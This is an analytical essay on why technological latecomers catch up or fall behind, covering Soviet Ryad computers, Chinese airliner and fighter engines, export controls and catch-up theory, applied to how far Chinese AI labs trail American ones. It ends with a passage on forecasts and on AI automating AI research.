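The Soviet Union started close behind the leaders in computing. Its first stored-program computer, the MESM, began working in 1951, two years after Britain's. Over the next decade the US pulled far ahead. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, explains that Soviet officials saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation, while American companies found a much larger market in office work. IBM built more than 14,000 1400-series machines between 1960 and 1963, while the Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 M-20 and M-220 computers in about 15 years.

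In 1965 Soviet factories began making the Ural-10, a family of three computers that was hard to program and badly suited to office work. They probably built no more than 1,000. IBM released a new family, the System/360, at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970. The Soviet Union and its allies then decided to copy the System/360.

The Soviet version of IBM's computers was called Ryad. Its circuits were different, but it used the same instructions, so it could run programs that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars to write. The engineers got it to work, but they took as long as IBM had taken to design the original. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, the project ran at least three years late.

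IBM delivered its first System/360s in 1965, and the Soviet bloc had several Ryad models, its copies of the System/360, in production by 1973. IBM began delivering the next family, the System/370, in 1971, and Goodman expected Ryad copies of it to go into serial production between 1979 and 1982. The first copies were about eight years behind IBM, and by Goodman's forecast the second would be eight to eleven years behind.

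The Soviet Union's own designs had done worse than its copies of IBM's System/360, though people often blame the decision to copy. Copying did tie Soviet engineers to a design that was already ageing, and they had to see IBM's next family before they could plan their own. But Japanese companies also copied the System/360, and Goodman calls them the most successful users of this approach. They were trying to win IBM's customers, so they had to make machines that were cheaper or better than the originals.

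Soviet factories had no such pressure. Planners judged them mainly on the number of processors they made, so printers, disk drives and repairs came second. Replacing a faulty part could take a year, compared with hours or days in the US. One agricultural institute in Uzbekistan used its Ryad for three hours a day instead of the expected 15, partly because it had no air conditioning and the computer overheated. Soviet customers with these problems couldn't change supplier, as American customers would have, so they had to wait for the government to act.

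### Why China still buys jet engines

China's first large airliner, the Y-10, flew in 1980 with American engines and never went into production. Development of the C919, which competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737, began in 2008, and the plane first carried paying passengers in 2023. Its maker, COMAC, buys the engines from CFM, a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran. Western companies also supply many other systems, including flight controls and electronics, often through joint ventures in China. COMAC delivered about a dozen C919s in 2024, while Airbus delivered 602 A320-family aircraft.

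The engine is the hardest part to replace. The gas driving its turbine is hotter than the melting point of the metal blades. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal, coat it with ceramic and blow cooler air through channels inside it. As with car engines, studying the finished part doesn't show how to make it, including how fast the metal has to cool in the mould.

Airlines also want an engine with a record of reliability. To fly up to three hours from the nearest airport, a twin-engine aircraft generally needs engines that shut down in flight no more than once every 50,000 hours. By a common statistical rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes three times as many hours without a single shutdown:

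3 × 50,000 = 150,000 hours

A fleet of 25 twin-engine aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a year to accumulate 150,000 engine hours. Ground tests can replace some of that experience, but a new manufacturer still needs airlines willing to fly its engine before it has much of a record.

China is developing the CJ-1000A engine for its C919 airliner, but the engine hadn't entered airline service by the end of 2025. COMAC, which makes the C919, still depends on imported engines, and the US can interrupt their supply. It suspended licences for supplying engines to COMAC in May 2025 and restored them in July.

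### Know-how that spies can't steal

Drawing on cases like this, the political scientists Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that countries save less than they used to by copying advanced weapons, because the weapons have become so complex. A follower now needs a very advanced industry before it can use a stolen design, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the experience of teams that have built such weapons before.

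A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components could interfere with each other, and the number of possible pairs rises from about 125,000 with 500 components to 45 billion with 300,000. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. In a jet engine, a part that is a tenth of a millimetre out can cause trouble. The software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in an American fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

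Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's weapon. Britain's HMS Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906, and Germany had its first comparable ship in service three years later. China has had far more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite globalised supply chains and large-scale cyber-espionage. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017, still using Russian engines.

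Robert Farley, who teaches international security, accepts the argument for the most complex weapons but questions how broadly it applies. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), he points out that many of the military technologies that spread, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master, so a country can change the military balance without copying an F-22.

A witness told Congress's China commission in 2014 that Chinese weapons had improved mainly because of better manufacturing and access to foreign technology through trade and espionage (USCC, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*). This is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's findings, because stolen designs can make a weak producer much better, especially once it has good factories, without making it as good as the leader.

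Their evidence also stops in 2018, and Chinese engines have improved since. Gilli and Gilli still listed engines and aerospace software among China's weaknesses when they answered Farley in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). By about 2021 China was fitting new J-20s with its own WS-10 engine, and by 2023 it was flight-testing a stronger one, the WS-15. This progress counts against any claim that latecomers can never acquire such knowledge, but it fits Gilli and Gilli's weaker claim that building it takes decades, since work on the WS-10 began in the 1980s.

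Their argument has stronger support in airliner engines. In 2021, a US court convicted a Chinese intelligence officer of trying to steal fan-blade technology from GE. China's C919 airliner still needs engines that GE helps to make.

### Do export controls last?

Critics of export controls often say the controls seldom work for long. The longest modern test of that claim is CoCom, a committee through which the US and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

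CoCom's controls did not stop the Soviet bloc from getting Western computers. Soviet bloc countries legally bought small and medium System/360s, and Goodman writes that they could obtain entire IBM systems illegally if they tried hard enough. The allies licensed some sales, and Time reported that the Soviet airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers for about $5 million each in 1975. The software was impossible to protect because thousands of customers around the world had copies. According to another CIA report, *Soviet RYAD Computers*, Soviet progress would have been even less impressive without Western equipment, some of it obtained in breach of the controls.

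Yet the Soviet Union never caught up. The controls must have made good components and machines more expensive and harder to get, but the idle computer in Uzbekistan suggests that the controls weren't the main cause of the failure. Goodman found that the country was already making more computers than it could support. More American computers would have helped particular users but wouldn't have fixed the repair service or the factories' incentives.

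Other controls had very different results:

- **Textile machines:** Britain banned exports of various textile machines from 1774 and didn't fully lift the restrictions until 1843. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, left for America with the designs in his head. He had a mill running in Rhode Island within two years.
- **Supercomputers:** In 2015 the US blocked sales of Intel processors to Chinese supercomputing centres. A year later China had the world's fastest supercomputer, built with Chinese processors that its engineers had been developing before the ban.
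- **Huawei:** The US restricted sales to the company in 2019 and cut it off from chips made with American technology in 2020. Its revenue fell by 29% in 2021, mostly because it couldn't get chips for its phones. It remained the largest maker of telecoms equipment and returned to high-end phones in 2023.

Critics are right that ideas and common goods usually get past export controls. But how well a control holds doesn't by itself determine whether the follower stays behind. The Soviet Union stayed behind even though CoCom leaked, and China built the world's fastest computer even though the ban on Intel processors largely held. Restrictions have lasted longest where few companies can make the product and the follower can't learn to make it quickly, as with jet engines and advanced lithography machines. In those cases, the difficulty of the technology explains much of the follower's lag.

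Governments also loosen controls themselves, usually because their own companies want the sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent changes to US chip rules, for example, could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Starting gap | Time taken | Scarce input | Leader's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
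| Japan, memory chips | About one generation | About a decade, to the early 1980s | Manufacturing skill | Minimum prices from 1986 | Led until the 1990s |
| Samsung, memory chips | About five years | Eight years from its first DRAM | Equipment, money and home customers | Alleged price-cutting | Took the lead in 1992 and kept it for decades |
| China, solar panels | Decades of research | About seven years to become the largest producer | Equipment and early customers | Tariffs and minimum prices, from 2012 | Dominates production |
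| Huawei, telecoms equipment | No products of its own | 25 years | Advanced chips and customers' trust | A lawsuit, then export controls | Largest supplier since 2012 |
| Germany, battleships | One generation | Three years | Money and shipyards | Britain built more ships | Comparable ships, but fewer |
| Soviet Union, computers | About two years in 1951 | Never caught up | Reliable parts, repairs and demanding customers | Export controls and better computers | At least eight years behind in 1979 |
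| China, airliners | Decades | 15 years to enter service, still behind | Engines and a safety record | Sold engines, with a brief suspension in 2025 | Depends on Western suppliers |
| China, fighter engines | Decades | More than 30 years, parity unproven | Materials and experience | Restrictions on military technology | Has its own engines |

In all four commercial successes, the follower could buy the equipment or parts it couldn't yet make, and it sold to customers who could have bought from someone else. Soviet computer makers had limited access to foreign equipment, and their customers had no other suppliers. COMAC can buy engines, but almost all its C919s have gone to Chinese airlines, most of them state-owned. The carmakers Hyundai and Proton fit the same pattern.

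But buying good machines and selling to demanding customers didn't guarantee success. Taiwanese companies also spent billions on DRAM factories, often using technology from the leading producers, and none of them took the lead. Germany's Qimonda, once one of the largest DRAM makers, went bankrupt in 2009. Samsung's decision to invest through a downturn looks wise in hindsight because the company survived.

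Eight cases are too few to separate one cause from another, and they aren't a fair sample. Most are famous because a follower won or a superpower lost, and Gilli and Gilli chose the battleships and the stealth fighter to test their theory. The catch-up times also depend on which starting date is used. Samsung took eight years to get from its first DRAM to the top, but Korean workers had been assembling chips for American companies since the mid-1960s.

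## What decides whether a latecomer succeeds, and does it hold for AI?

Economists can explain fairly well how Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones. Copying costs less than inventing, and followers have more to copy when the leader is moving fast. Overtaking is harder to explain. In most theories, it requires a new technology that makes the leaders' experience less valuable, as electric motors devalued decades of engine research. AI has changed a great deal since 2022, but American labs introduced most of the biggest changes.

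### The advantages of starting late

Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, argued that latecomers industrialise differently from pioneers because they can buy the newest machines straight away. They have few old factories to protect, so they can grow in a sudden spurt and build larger plants than the pioneers began with. But those plants cost more than local businesses can raise. In Germany the big banks supplied much of the money, and in Russia, which was poorer, the state did. Similarly, Samsung's other businesses covered seven years of losses on its memory chips.

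Not all poor countries have caught up, so starting late is not simply an advantage. Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, looked at a century of growth in countries that are now industrialised. Those that started with lower productivity tended to grow faster, but the tendency was strong only in the 25 years after the Second World War. Abramovitz explains that Western countries had a large backlog of proven methods they had not yet used after the war, including ways of organising factories and businesses.

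A country can use such a backlog only if it has what Abramovitz called social capability, meaning educated people, competent companies, and banks and governments that support them. *Capabilities, Competitiveness, Nations* (Fagerberg and Srholec, 2020) distinguishes this from the narrower technological capability that Linsu Kim studied in Korean companies. The Soviet Union had engineers who could copy an IBM computer, but it lacked the repair services and sales incentives to make the copies useful. China's AI companies have both kinds of capability, so the theory correctly predicts that they would follow the US labs closely.

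### When a new technology gives latecomers an opening

*Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target* (Pérez, 2001) restates a theory that Pérez and Luc Soete published in 1988. They divided the life of a technology into four phases and argued that newcomers can enter most easily in the first and last. By the last phase, the machines are so standardised that unskilled workers can run them. But little growth or profit is left, so a country that enters then can build up basic industry without catching up.

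Latecomers have a better chance early in a technological revolution, when much of the knowledge is available from universities and a company can start with a small investment. Experience with the old technology can even be a handicap. In the middle phases, the pioneers' patents, suppliers and accumulated experience keep newcomers out.

Large language models seem to have left the early phase, when entering the field was cheap. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all current models, in 2017, and for several years a small team could build a respectable model. By 2026, training a flagship model took thousands of chips running for months, and the leading US labs published little of their research. DeepSeek and Moonshot entered early enough, but a company starting now would have a much harder time.

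The theory doesn't explain why the leaders wouldn't adopt the new technology first. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) offers a reason based on wages. In its model, Britain leads in manufacturing and pays higher wages than America. A new technology then appears that will become better than the old one, but only after years of practice.

Suppose it starts with 70% of the output per worker that British companies get from the old technology, and that American wages are half as high. A British company would lose 30% of its output by switching. An American company could use the new technology and have a lower labour cost for each item:

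0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 71% of the British cost

American companies therefore adopt the technology, improve with practice and eventually overtake the British ones. Each British company has reason not to switch early. In the model, experience spreads to every company in the same country, so a company that switches early takes the loss without gaining an advantage over its domestic competitors.

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for overtaking in this way:

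- Wages in the leading country are much higher than in the challenger.
- The new technology looks worse at first to experienced producers.
- Experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one.
- The new technology can eventually become much more productive.

Korean companies didn't always need such a break. Lee and Lim's *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging* (2001) studied six industries and found three ways of catching up. In consumer electronics, personal computers and machine tools, Korean companies followed the leaders' path. In memory chips and cars, they followed it but skipped some stages. In mobile phones, they took a new path by adopting CDMA, a digital standard that was not yet established.

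Lee and Lim count both skipping stages and taking a new path as leapfrogging. How easily a company can do either depends on its own effort and knowledge, how much each advance builds on earlier ones, and how predictable the next advance is. They disagree with Perez and Soete about how newcomers enter an industry. The Korean companies did so by working with foreign companies rather than generating the knowledge themselves. Samsung, for example, developed CDMA early on with the American company Qualcomm.

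### Why leaders lose, and why some don't

Many industries have changed leaders several times. Lee and Malerba (2017), in *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, explain this with three kinds of "windows of opportunity", which can open when technology changes, demand changes, or governments change the rules. A recession counts as a change in demand because it weakens established companies and makes equipment cheaper, which is how Samsung got its larger wafers at a discount.

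A latecomer still has to be ready to use the window, and the leader has to respond badly or slowly. Motorola, which pioneered mobile phones, kept investing heavily in analogue ones as digital standards spread, and Nokia took the lead. Lee and Malerba call this an incumbent trap. They also point out that leaders can lose without making an obvious mistake.

They also describe industries that didn't follow this pattern. Ireland's software industry began to catch up with America's but never took the lead. Korea has kept its lead in memory chips, and old and new leaders share the car market. The US lost its lead in video games and later regained it. Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017) reproduced these outcomes in a computer model by changing the size of the technological break, how closely companies were tied to the old technology, and how capable the leaders were at the start. A latecomer that gets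 close to the leaders therefore won't necessarily overtake them.

### A model of following

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps described how a follower learns from a leader. Let T be the leader's level of technology, which grows at a rate g, and let A be the follower's level. The follower improves in proportion to the distance between them:

dA/dt = c × (T − A)

Here dA/dt is the follower's rate of improvement, and c measures how quickly the follower learns. Nelson and Phelps made c depend on education. For an AI lab, c would also depend on chips and on how much the lab can find out about the leaders' methods. If the leader stopped improving, a follower with c = 1 per year would close 63% of the gap in a year.

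If the leader keeps improving, the follower eventually settles at a constant share s of the leader's level. It then grows at the same rate g, so its level A = sT rises by g × sT. Putting this into the equation gives:

g × s = c × (1 − s), so s = c ÷ (c + g)

The lag L is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. L years ago the leader's level was e^(−gL) times what it is now. Setting this equal to s gives:

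L = ln(1 + g/c) ÷ g

| Leader's growth, g (per year) | Follower's learning, c (per year) | Follower's share of the leader's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | One half | 8.3 months |
| 2 | 1 | One third | 6.6 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | One third | 13.2 months |

When the leader's growth rate doubles, the follower falls from half the leader's level to a third, but its lag shortens by almost two months. The follower improves faster because it has more to copy, and the leader passes through each level more quickly. This may partly explain why the Chinese lag didn't lengthen when the best AI scores began to rise faster in 2024. If the follower's learning slows instead, it falls further behind in both level and time.

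In the model, T grows by a constant percentage a year, while ECI scores have recently risen by a roughly constant number of points a year. If ECI points track the logarithm of T, doubling the leader's growth rate would shorten the time lag but widen the gap in points by 58%.

The model also suggests how losing access to chips or American models might affect the lag. With g = 1, a six-month lag implies that c is about 1.54. If c halved, the lag would eventually grow to ten months rather than double to 12, because the widening gap would give the follower more to copy. Five months after the change, the lag would be just under eight months. These figures only illustrate the model, since nobody has measured c for Chinese labs.

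The biggest thing the model leaves out is overtaking. The follower learns only from the leader, so its progress slows to nothing as it gets close. A simple change is to let the follower do research of its own, which would raise its level at a rate r even with nobody to copy:

dA/dt = c × (T − A) + r × A, which gives s = c ÷ (c + g − r)

With c = g = 1 and r = 0.5, the follower reaches two thirds of the leader's level and the lag falls from 8.3 to 4.9 months. The follower draws level only when r equals g, and moves ahead only if its own research is faster than the leader's. Better copying alone can't do either, however large c becomes.

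The model also has a fixed c and a leader that never learns from the follower. But in AI, the US government and American labs are trying to reduce c, and American labs can use the methods that Chinese labs publish. The model leaves out the possibility, which Brezis and colleagues add, that a new technology makes past progress less useful.

### Six factors in AI

The theories and the earlier cases suggest six things to check. Each has a fairly close parallel in another industry:

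| Factor | Closest past case | Effect on Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| How much knowledge is written down | Early textile machines | Helps them stay close |
| Speed of product cycles | Memory chips in the 1970s | Helps them enter, but makes drawing level hard |
| Restricted inputs | Airliner engines | Holds them back |
| Scale | Proton against Hyundai | Favours the US leaders |
| Home demand | Japanese cars in the 1950s | Keeps many labs in business, but brings in little revenue |
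| New technology that devalues leaders' assets | Microprocessors, where Intel kept its lead | Gives them no opening so far |

Much of what a lab needs to know is in papers, code and published weights. A few people can bring much of the rest with them, as Samuel Slater did for his cotton mill. Chan told Congress that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese labs' papers, so Chinese labs can do more than follow instructions. Jet-engine makers struggle far more with unwritten knowledge, partly because they need years to find out whether a copied part lasts. An AI lab can often test a copied method on a small model within days.

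Brezis and colleagues assume that experience stays within a country because people pass it on face to face. That assumption fits AI less well than the industries they had in mind. More than half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers the Hoover Institution traced had worked or studied only in China. But the know-how for running the largest training runs is still mostly in American labs.

Fast product cycles help newcomers because old knowledge soon loses its value. Keun Lee, who co-wrote three of the studies above, has argued elsewhere that latecomers should choose industries with short cycles for this reason. A company that missed the chatbots of 2022 has lost little by 2026. But with fast cycles, a lab that matches today's best model will probably be behind again by the time it releases its own. Japanese memory makers had this problem until they developed two generations of chip at once.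 A Chinese lab could likewise aim for the model that US labs will have next year, but it would need the compute to train it and would have nobody to copy.

AI looks more like airliners than cars in its dependence on inputs that can be restricted. Chinese labs rely on chips that the US can withhold, whereas Hyundai could buy engines and Samsung could buy chipmaking machines. But the comparison with airliners is a little too pessimistic, because a lab can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them or training for longer, while an airliner can carry only so many engines.

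In Lee and Malerba's terms, the same restrictions have opened a window for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Chan cites an estimate that Chinese companies had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Chinese companies gained share partly because Nvidia was kept out, so the gain doesn't show that their chips have improved as much as their sales have.

Chinese labs are at a disadvantage because pretraining a model costs the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion, and they have less revenue to cover that cost. In September 2026, six major Chinese companies together earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A training programme that cost 5% of the two American companies' revenue would cost half of the six Chinese companies' combined revenue. Proton had the same difficulty paying for new engines from sales of 200,000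 cars a year.

Recessions can help a challenger overcome this disadvantage, but AI has been booming. In April 2026, Chan estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year. None of them was making the mistake of American memory companies, which tended to cut investment when sales fell.

China's home market is large and partly protected, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there. The government is also trying to increase demand. Its AI Plus plan aims to integrate AI deeply into six areas, reaching 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to American Affairs. Such targets could lead companies to install AI that they barely use, much as Soviet factories met their targets with computers that customers couldn't keep running. Unlike Soviet customers, though, Chinese customers can choose among dozens of suppliers.

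Local governments also subsidize computing power, usually with vouchers that cover 30% to 60% of a company's costs. A typical voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 70,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or about 3% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Even Hangzhou's largest vouchers, at $1.1 million, would cover only a fifth of that training. The vouchers help small companies adapt models, but they won't cover the cost of training a flagship model.

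They also favour Chinese chips only slightly. Beijing's city government repays 40% of the cost of Chinese computing power and 30% for foreign computing power. The 2016 battery rule was much stricter, because it denied the subsidy to any car with a foreign supplier's battery.

### Is a new technology hurting the leaders?

Chinese labs meet few of the four conditions that Brezis and colleagues set for overtaking. They do pay much lower salaries, but compute usually costs a frontier lab more than salaries do, and Chinese labs get less compute for their money. OpenAI introduced reasoning models, the biggest change since ChatGPT, and its pretraining experience and chips were still useful for them.

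Google may have fallen into an incumbent trap when it published the transformer and then let OpenAI launch the first hugely popular chatbot. But OpenAI is also American, so a leading AI company can be overtaken without its country losing the lead.

Robots are a more promising candidate. If human-level AI needs experience of the physical world, as some Chinese researchers think, the leaders' collections of text could lose some of their value. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese makers of electric cars, phones and batteries already produce many of the parts these robots need.

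Yet US companies are working on robots, whereas many carmakers ignored electric cars. Chan says people in the industry widely regard Tesla and Google's Waymo as the leaders in self-driving technology, and he ranks Google DeepMind's robot models among the best. He thinks the Americans may struggle to make robots in large numbers. China could then lead in selling robots while the best AI models for running them remain American. Training those models also takes advanced chips, so a shift to robots wouldn't remove the chip shortage that holds Chinese labs back now.

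### Comparisons with phones, cars and computers

The Taiwanese computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee has compared the AI contest between the US and China to the iPhone's contest with Android, with American companies selling closed products and Chinese companies spreading open systems. The comparison fits use and revenue well. Android runs on most of the world's smartphones, while Apple has earned most of the industry's profit. Chinese models likewise have more downloads, while American models bring in more revenue.

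The Android comparison is less useful for judging who will have the best model. Google gave Android away because it earned money from advertising on phones, and no Chinese start-up has a business like that to support its models. Android phone makers could also buy excellent processors and screens. Even if Chinese models became as widespread as Android, the technical lead might not change. In Shin's example, Samsung passed Toshiba in sales of NAND flash memory, the kind that stores photos on a phone, but Toshiba seemed to remain just as good at developing the chips.

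According to American Affairs, Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers* argued instead that after a fundamental breakthrough, the advantage would pass from elite researchers to "an army of tinkerers" who apply it. That would suit China, which has many engineers and companies. But Lee was writing four years before ChatGPT, and elite labs have kept making large advances since then. His argument was premature about frontier development, though it may still prove right about the use of AI.

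Yao Shunyu's comparison with electric cars has the opposite weakness. He expects that the leading AI company could be Chinese, which is a claim about the frontier. But Chinese AI companies lack the advantages that helped Chinese carmakers most, which were being able to make or buy every important part and having many foreign competitors that were slow to respond.

In *Green windows of opportunity*, Lema, Fu and Rabellotti (2020) also warn that openings for latecomers in green industries differ markedly from those in traditional ones. Governments created much of the early demand for solar panels and electric cars, whereas AI companies already have more customers than they can easily serve. Binz et al. (2020) compared four green industries and found that leadership changed at very different speeds even among them.

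American Affairs argues that China became America's equal by manufacturing good-enough products and selling them at very low prices, and that Americans who dismiss cheap Chinese models are about to be surprised again. This strategy works when customers can make up for lower quality by buying more. For example, a customer with slightly less efficient solar panels can usually install a few more and get the same electricity. Cheap models can likewise replace expensive ones for sorting emails or answering simple questions. But if a model can't find the flaw in a difficult proof, running ten copies may not help.

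In 2020, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, wrote that China looked less likely to overtake the US in AI than Japan had looked to dominate computing in the 1980s. They thought both countries lacked the ability to make radical breakthroughs. But Japan did take over memory chips, where companies could win by manufacturing better. China's chances may therefore depend on which parts of AI reward good engineering more than new ideas. Serving models cheaply may be one of them, and Chinese labs have done well at it.

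### Does spreading AI matter more than inventing it?

All these comparisons are about who will make the best product. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that is the wrong question for a technology like AI. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), he calls AI a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry and depends on other inventions to be fully useful. Electricity was another. Factories gained much more from it once they had changed their layout, and homes needed appliances to make full use of it.

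Ding's main historical example is the rise of the US between 1870 and 1914. He argues that the US pulled ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across almost all of its manufacturing, rather than by dominating the most important inventions in new industries such as electricity and chemicals. On this view, a country whose best model was months behind could still gain more from AI if its companies used it better.

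That sounds encouraging for China, with its cheap open models and official adoption targets. But Ding thinks that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. His evidence includes the following:

- **Cloud computing:** In 2018, more than 85% of US companies used it, over twice the Chinese share.
- **Small companies:** A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized companies had started using data to predict demand or improve their operations.
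- **Digital access:** China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to digital technology and its use, 67 places below the US.
- **Research links:** From 2015 to 2019, the US produced more than twice as many AI papers written jointly by university and company researchers.

He also blames government policy. Internet censorship and rules that keep data in China make foreign cloud services harder to use, and large state companies have been reluctant to trust outside clouds with their data.

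Most of this evidence is from before ChatGPT, which weakens it, and some of it measures ordinary computing rather than AI. Ding says that China has less than half as many AI specialists as the US, but by 2025 more authors at a leading AI conference worked in China than in the US. But newer figures on AI use support him. Microsoft estimates that in late 2025 the share of people using AI was still much lower in China than in the US.

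Kaiser Kuo, a podcast host who used to work at the Chinese search company Baidu, takes the opposite view in the World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*. He objects that Ding measured a country's ability to spread AI by counting institutions with a paper at one of three leading conferences. The measure is narrow, but Ding's 2024 essay doesn't rely on it. Kuo's own evidence is China's rapid adoption of mobile payments, high-speed rail and industrial robots.

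Ding accepts that China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail quickly, but considers them exceptions. A payment app works the same way for everyone, and the state could build the railways itself, but using AI in a small factory means changing how that factory works. Robots are better evidence for Kuo than payments or rail, because companies have to fit them into their production. By 2023 China had more industrial robots per factory worker than the US. Ding had listed robots among the technologies that Chinese companies were slow to adopt, so at least that part of his case is out of date.

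Neither shows that wide use would give China the best models. Ding's argument is mainly about economic growth, and a six-month lag matters little to growth if companies take decades to reorganise around a technology.

The lag would matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development. American Affairs describes a common American belief that progress will accelerate rapidly once AI can outperform experts in almost every field, and that the first country to get there will gain a decisive advantage. Ding's history can't rule this out, because although machine tools helped people make better machine tools, people still had to design each improvement.

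## What do forecasters expect, and what could change the gap?

Most forecasters expect Chinese labs to keep matching each US advance some months later, and few give them a good chance of taking the lead soon. AI that speeds up AI research would probably widen the gap. A US slowdown would narrow it, though perhaps by less than people assume, and a change in AI methods could widen or narrow it.

### Forecasts made in 2026

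Few people have tried to forecast the lag itself. In Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), only 11 forecasters estimated the US lead on several benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Most other questions are about whether a Chinese lab will reach a certain score or rank. Some of the forecasts below come from a Beijing conference covered in The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, and one comes from a small betting market, Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* Two are by Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global emergencies. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, gives a conditional forecast in *2028* (2026).

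| Date | Forecaster | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Justin Lin, head of Alibaba's Qwen models | Will a Chinese company surpass the leading US labs within three to five years? | Less than 20% |
| January 2026 | Yao Shunyu, Tencent | Could the leading AI company be Chinese in three to five years? | Yes, no probability given |
| April 2026 | Sentinel | When will an open model match Claude Mythos Preview? | 15 December 2026 on average (90% range: May 2026 to May 2028) |
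| May 2026 | Polymarket traders | Will a Chinese model top Arena's overall text ranking at any point before 2027? | 9% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | How far ahead could the US be by 2028? | 12 to 24 months with tighter controls, near parity or worse without them |
| June 2026 | Tang Jie, Z.ai | When will China match Claude Fable 5? | Before the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | Sentinel | Will a Chinese model score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027? | 73% |
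| December 2026 | Kyle Chan, Brookings | Where is the gap heading in the near term? | Wider |

Sentinel's 73% is the chance that a Chinese model will score 160, which is a much lower bar than catching up with the US. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, so a Chinese model needs only 2.7 more points, or a little over two months of progress at 14 points a year. The forecasters chose 160 to represent Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. A Chinese model that reached that level in March 2027 would be nine months behind, longer than the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI found. Even so, one forecaster warned that a chip shortage could stop Chinese scores from rising on trend.

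The Polymarket market is closer to the question of who will lead, but traders had bet only about $10,600 on it, so the 9% is weak evidence.

Lin was doubtful because of computing power. According to the South China Morning Post, he said that US labs put huge amounts of it into research for next-generation models, while Chinese labs use most of theirs to meet daily demand. Tang warned at the same conference that the gap might be growing, because US labs had promising work they hadn't released. Five months later he made his much bolder forecast about Fable 5. Kimi K3 came close enough that whether he was right depends on which test is used.

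Chan's forecast is the only one in the table made after the US rule of November 2026. He also told VOA that moving to domestic chips could make China less dependent on foreign supply over time.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, predicted in 2017 that China would catch up with the US in AI by 2020 and be better by 2025. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was seven and a half months behind on the ECI. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top US model on one leaderboard, Arena, in February 2025, according to The Next Web (2026), but that falls short of the lead Schmidt predicted.

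Underestimating China was also common. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that many people counted China out, but that he saw a clear path for it to become competitive, partly because US labs guarded their secrets so badly. Schmidt said that year that the US was two or three years ahead, but the lag was 14 months at its longest, in May 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Aschenbrenner was right that China would compete, though nobody has shown that stolen secrets made the difference.

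The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by another former OpenAI researcher, did better. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put the leading Chinese lab about six months behind in mid-2026. The actual lag was between four and five months when Kimi K3 came out and almost six by September. The scenario also has China stealing the weights of a leading US model in early 2027, which can't be checked yet.

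The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake the US on a major leaderboard within a year. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this as correct because Kimi K3 topped Arena's web development ranking. But the prediction failed by the standard in State of AI Report's earlier *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, which said that the result should cover broad capability and that a win on a narrow task wouldn't count.

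Since mid-2024, a constant forecast that China would lag by about six months would have been more accurate than either Schmidt's optimism about China or his later pessimism. This is a good reason to distrust dramatic forecasts, but it is little help in predicting what happens if the conditions behind the steady lag change.

### AI that does AI research

A lab currently needs both researchers and chips to make progress, and China has plenty of researchers. If AI systems take over the research, the number of researchers a lab has will depend on how many copies of its model it can run, so chips will matter even more.

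Suppose that research output equals the square root of researchers times compute, and that two countries have equal numbers of researchers but one has nine times the compute. Its output is then:

√(1 × 9) = 3 times as high

If AI systems replace the human researchers, the country with more chips also has nine times as many researchers:

√(9 × 9) = 9 times as high

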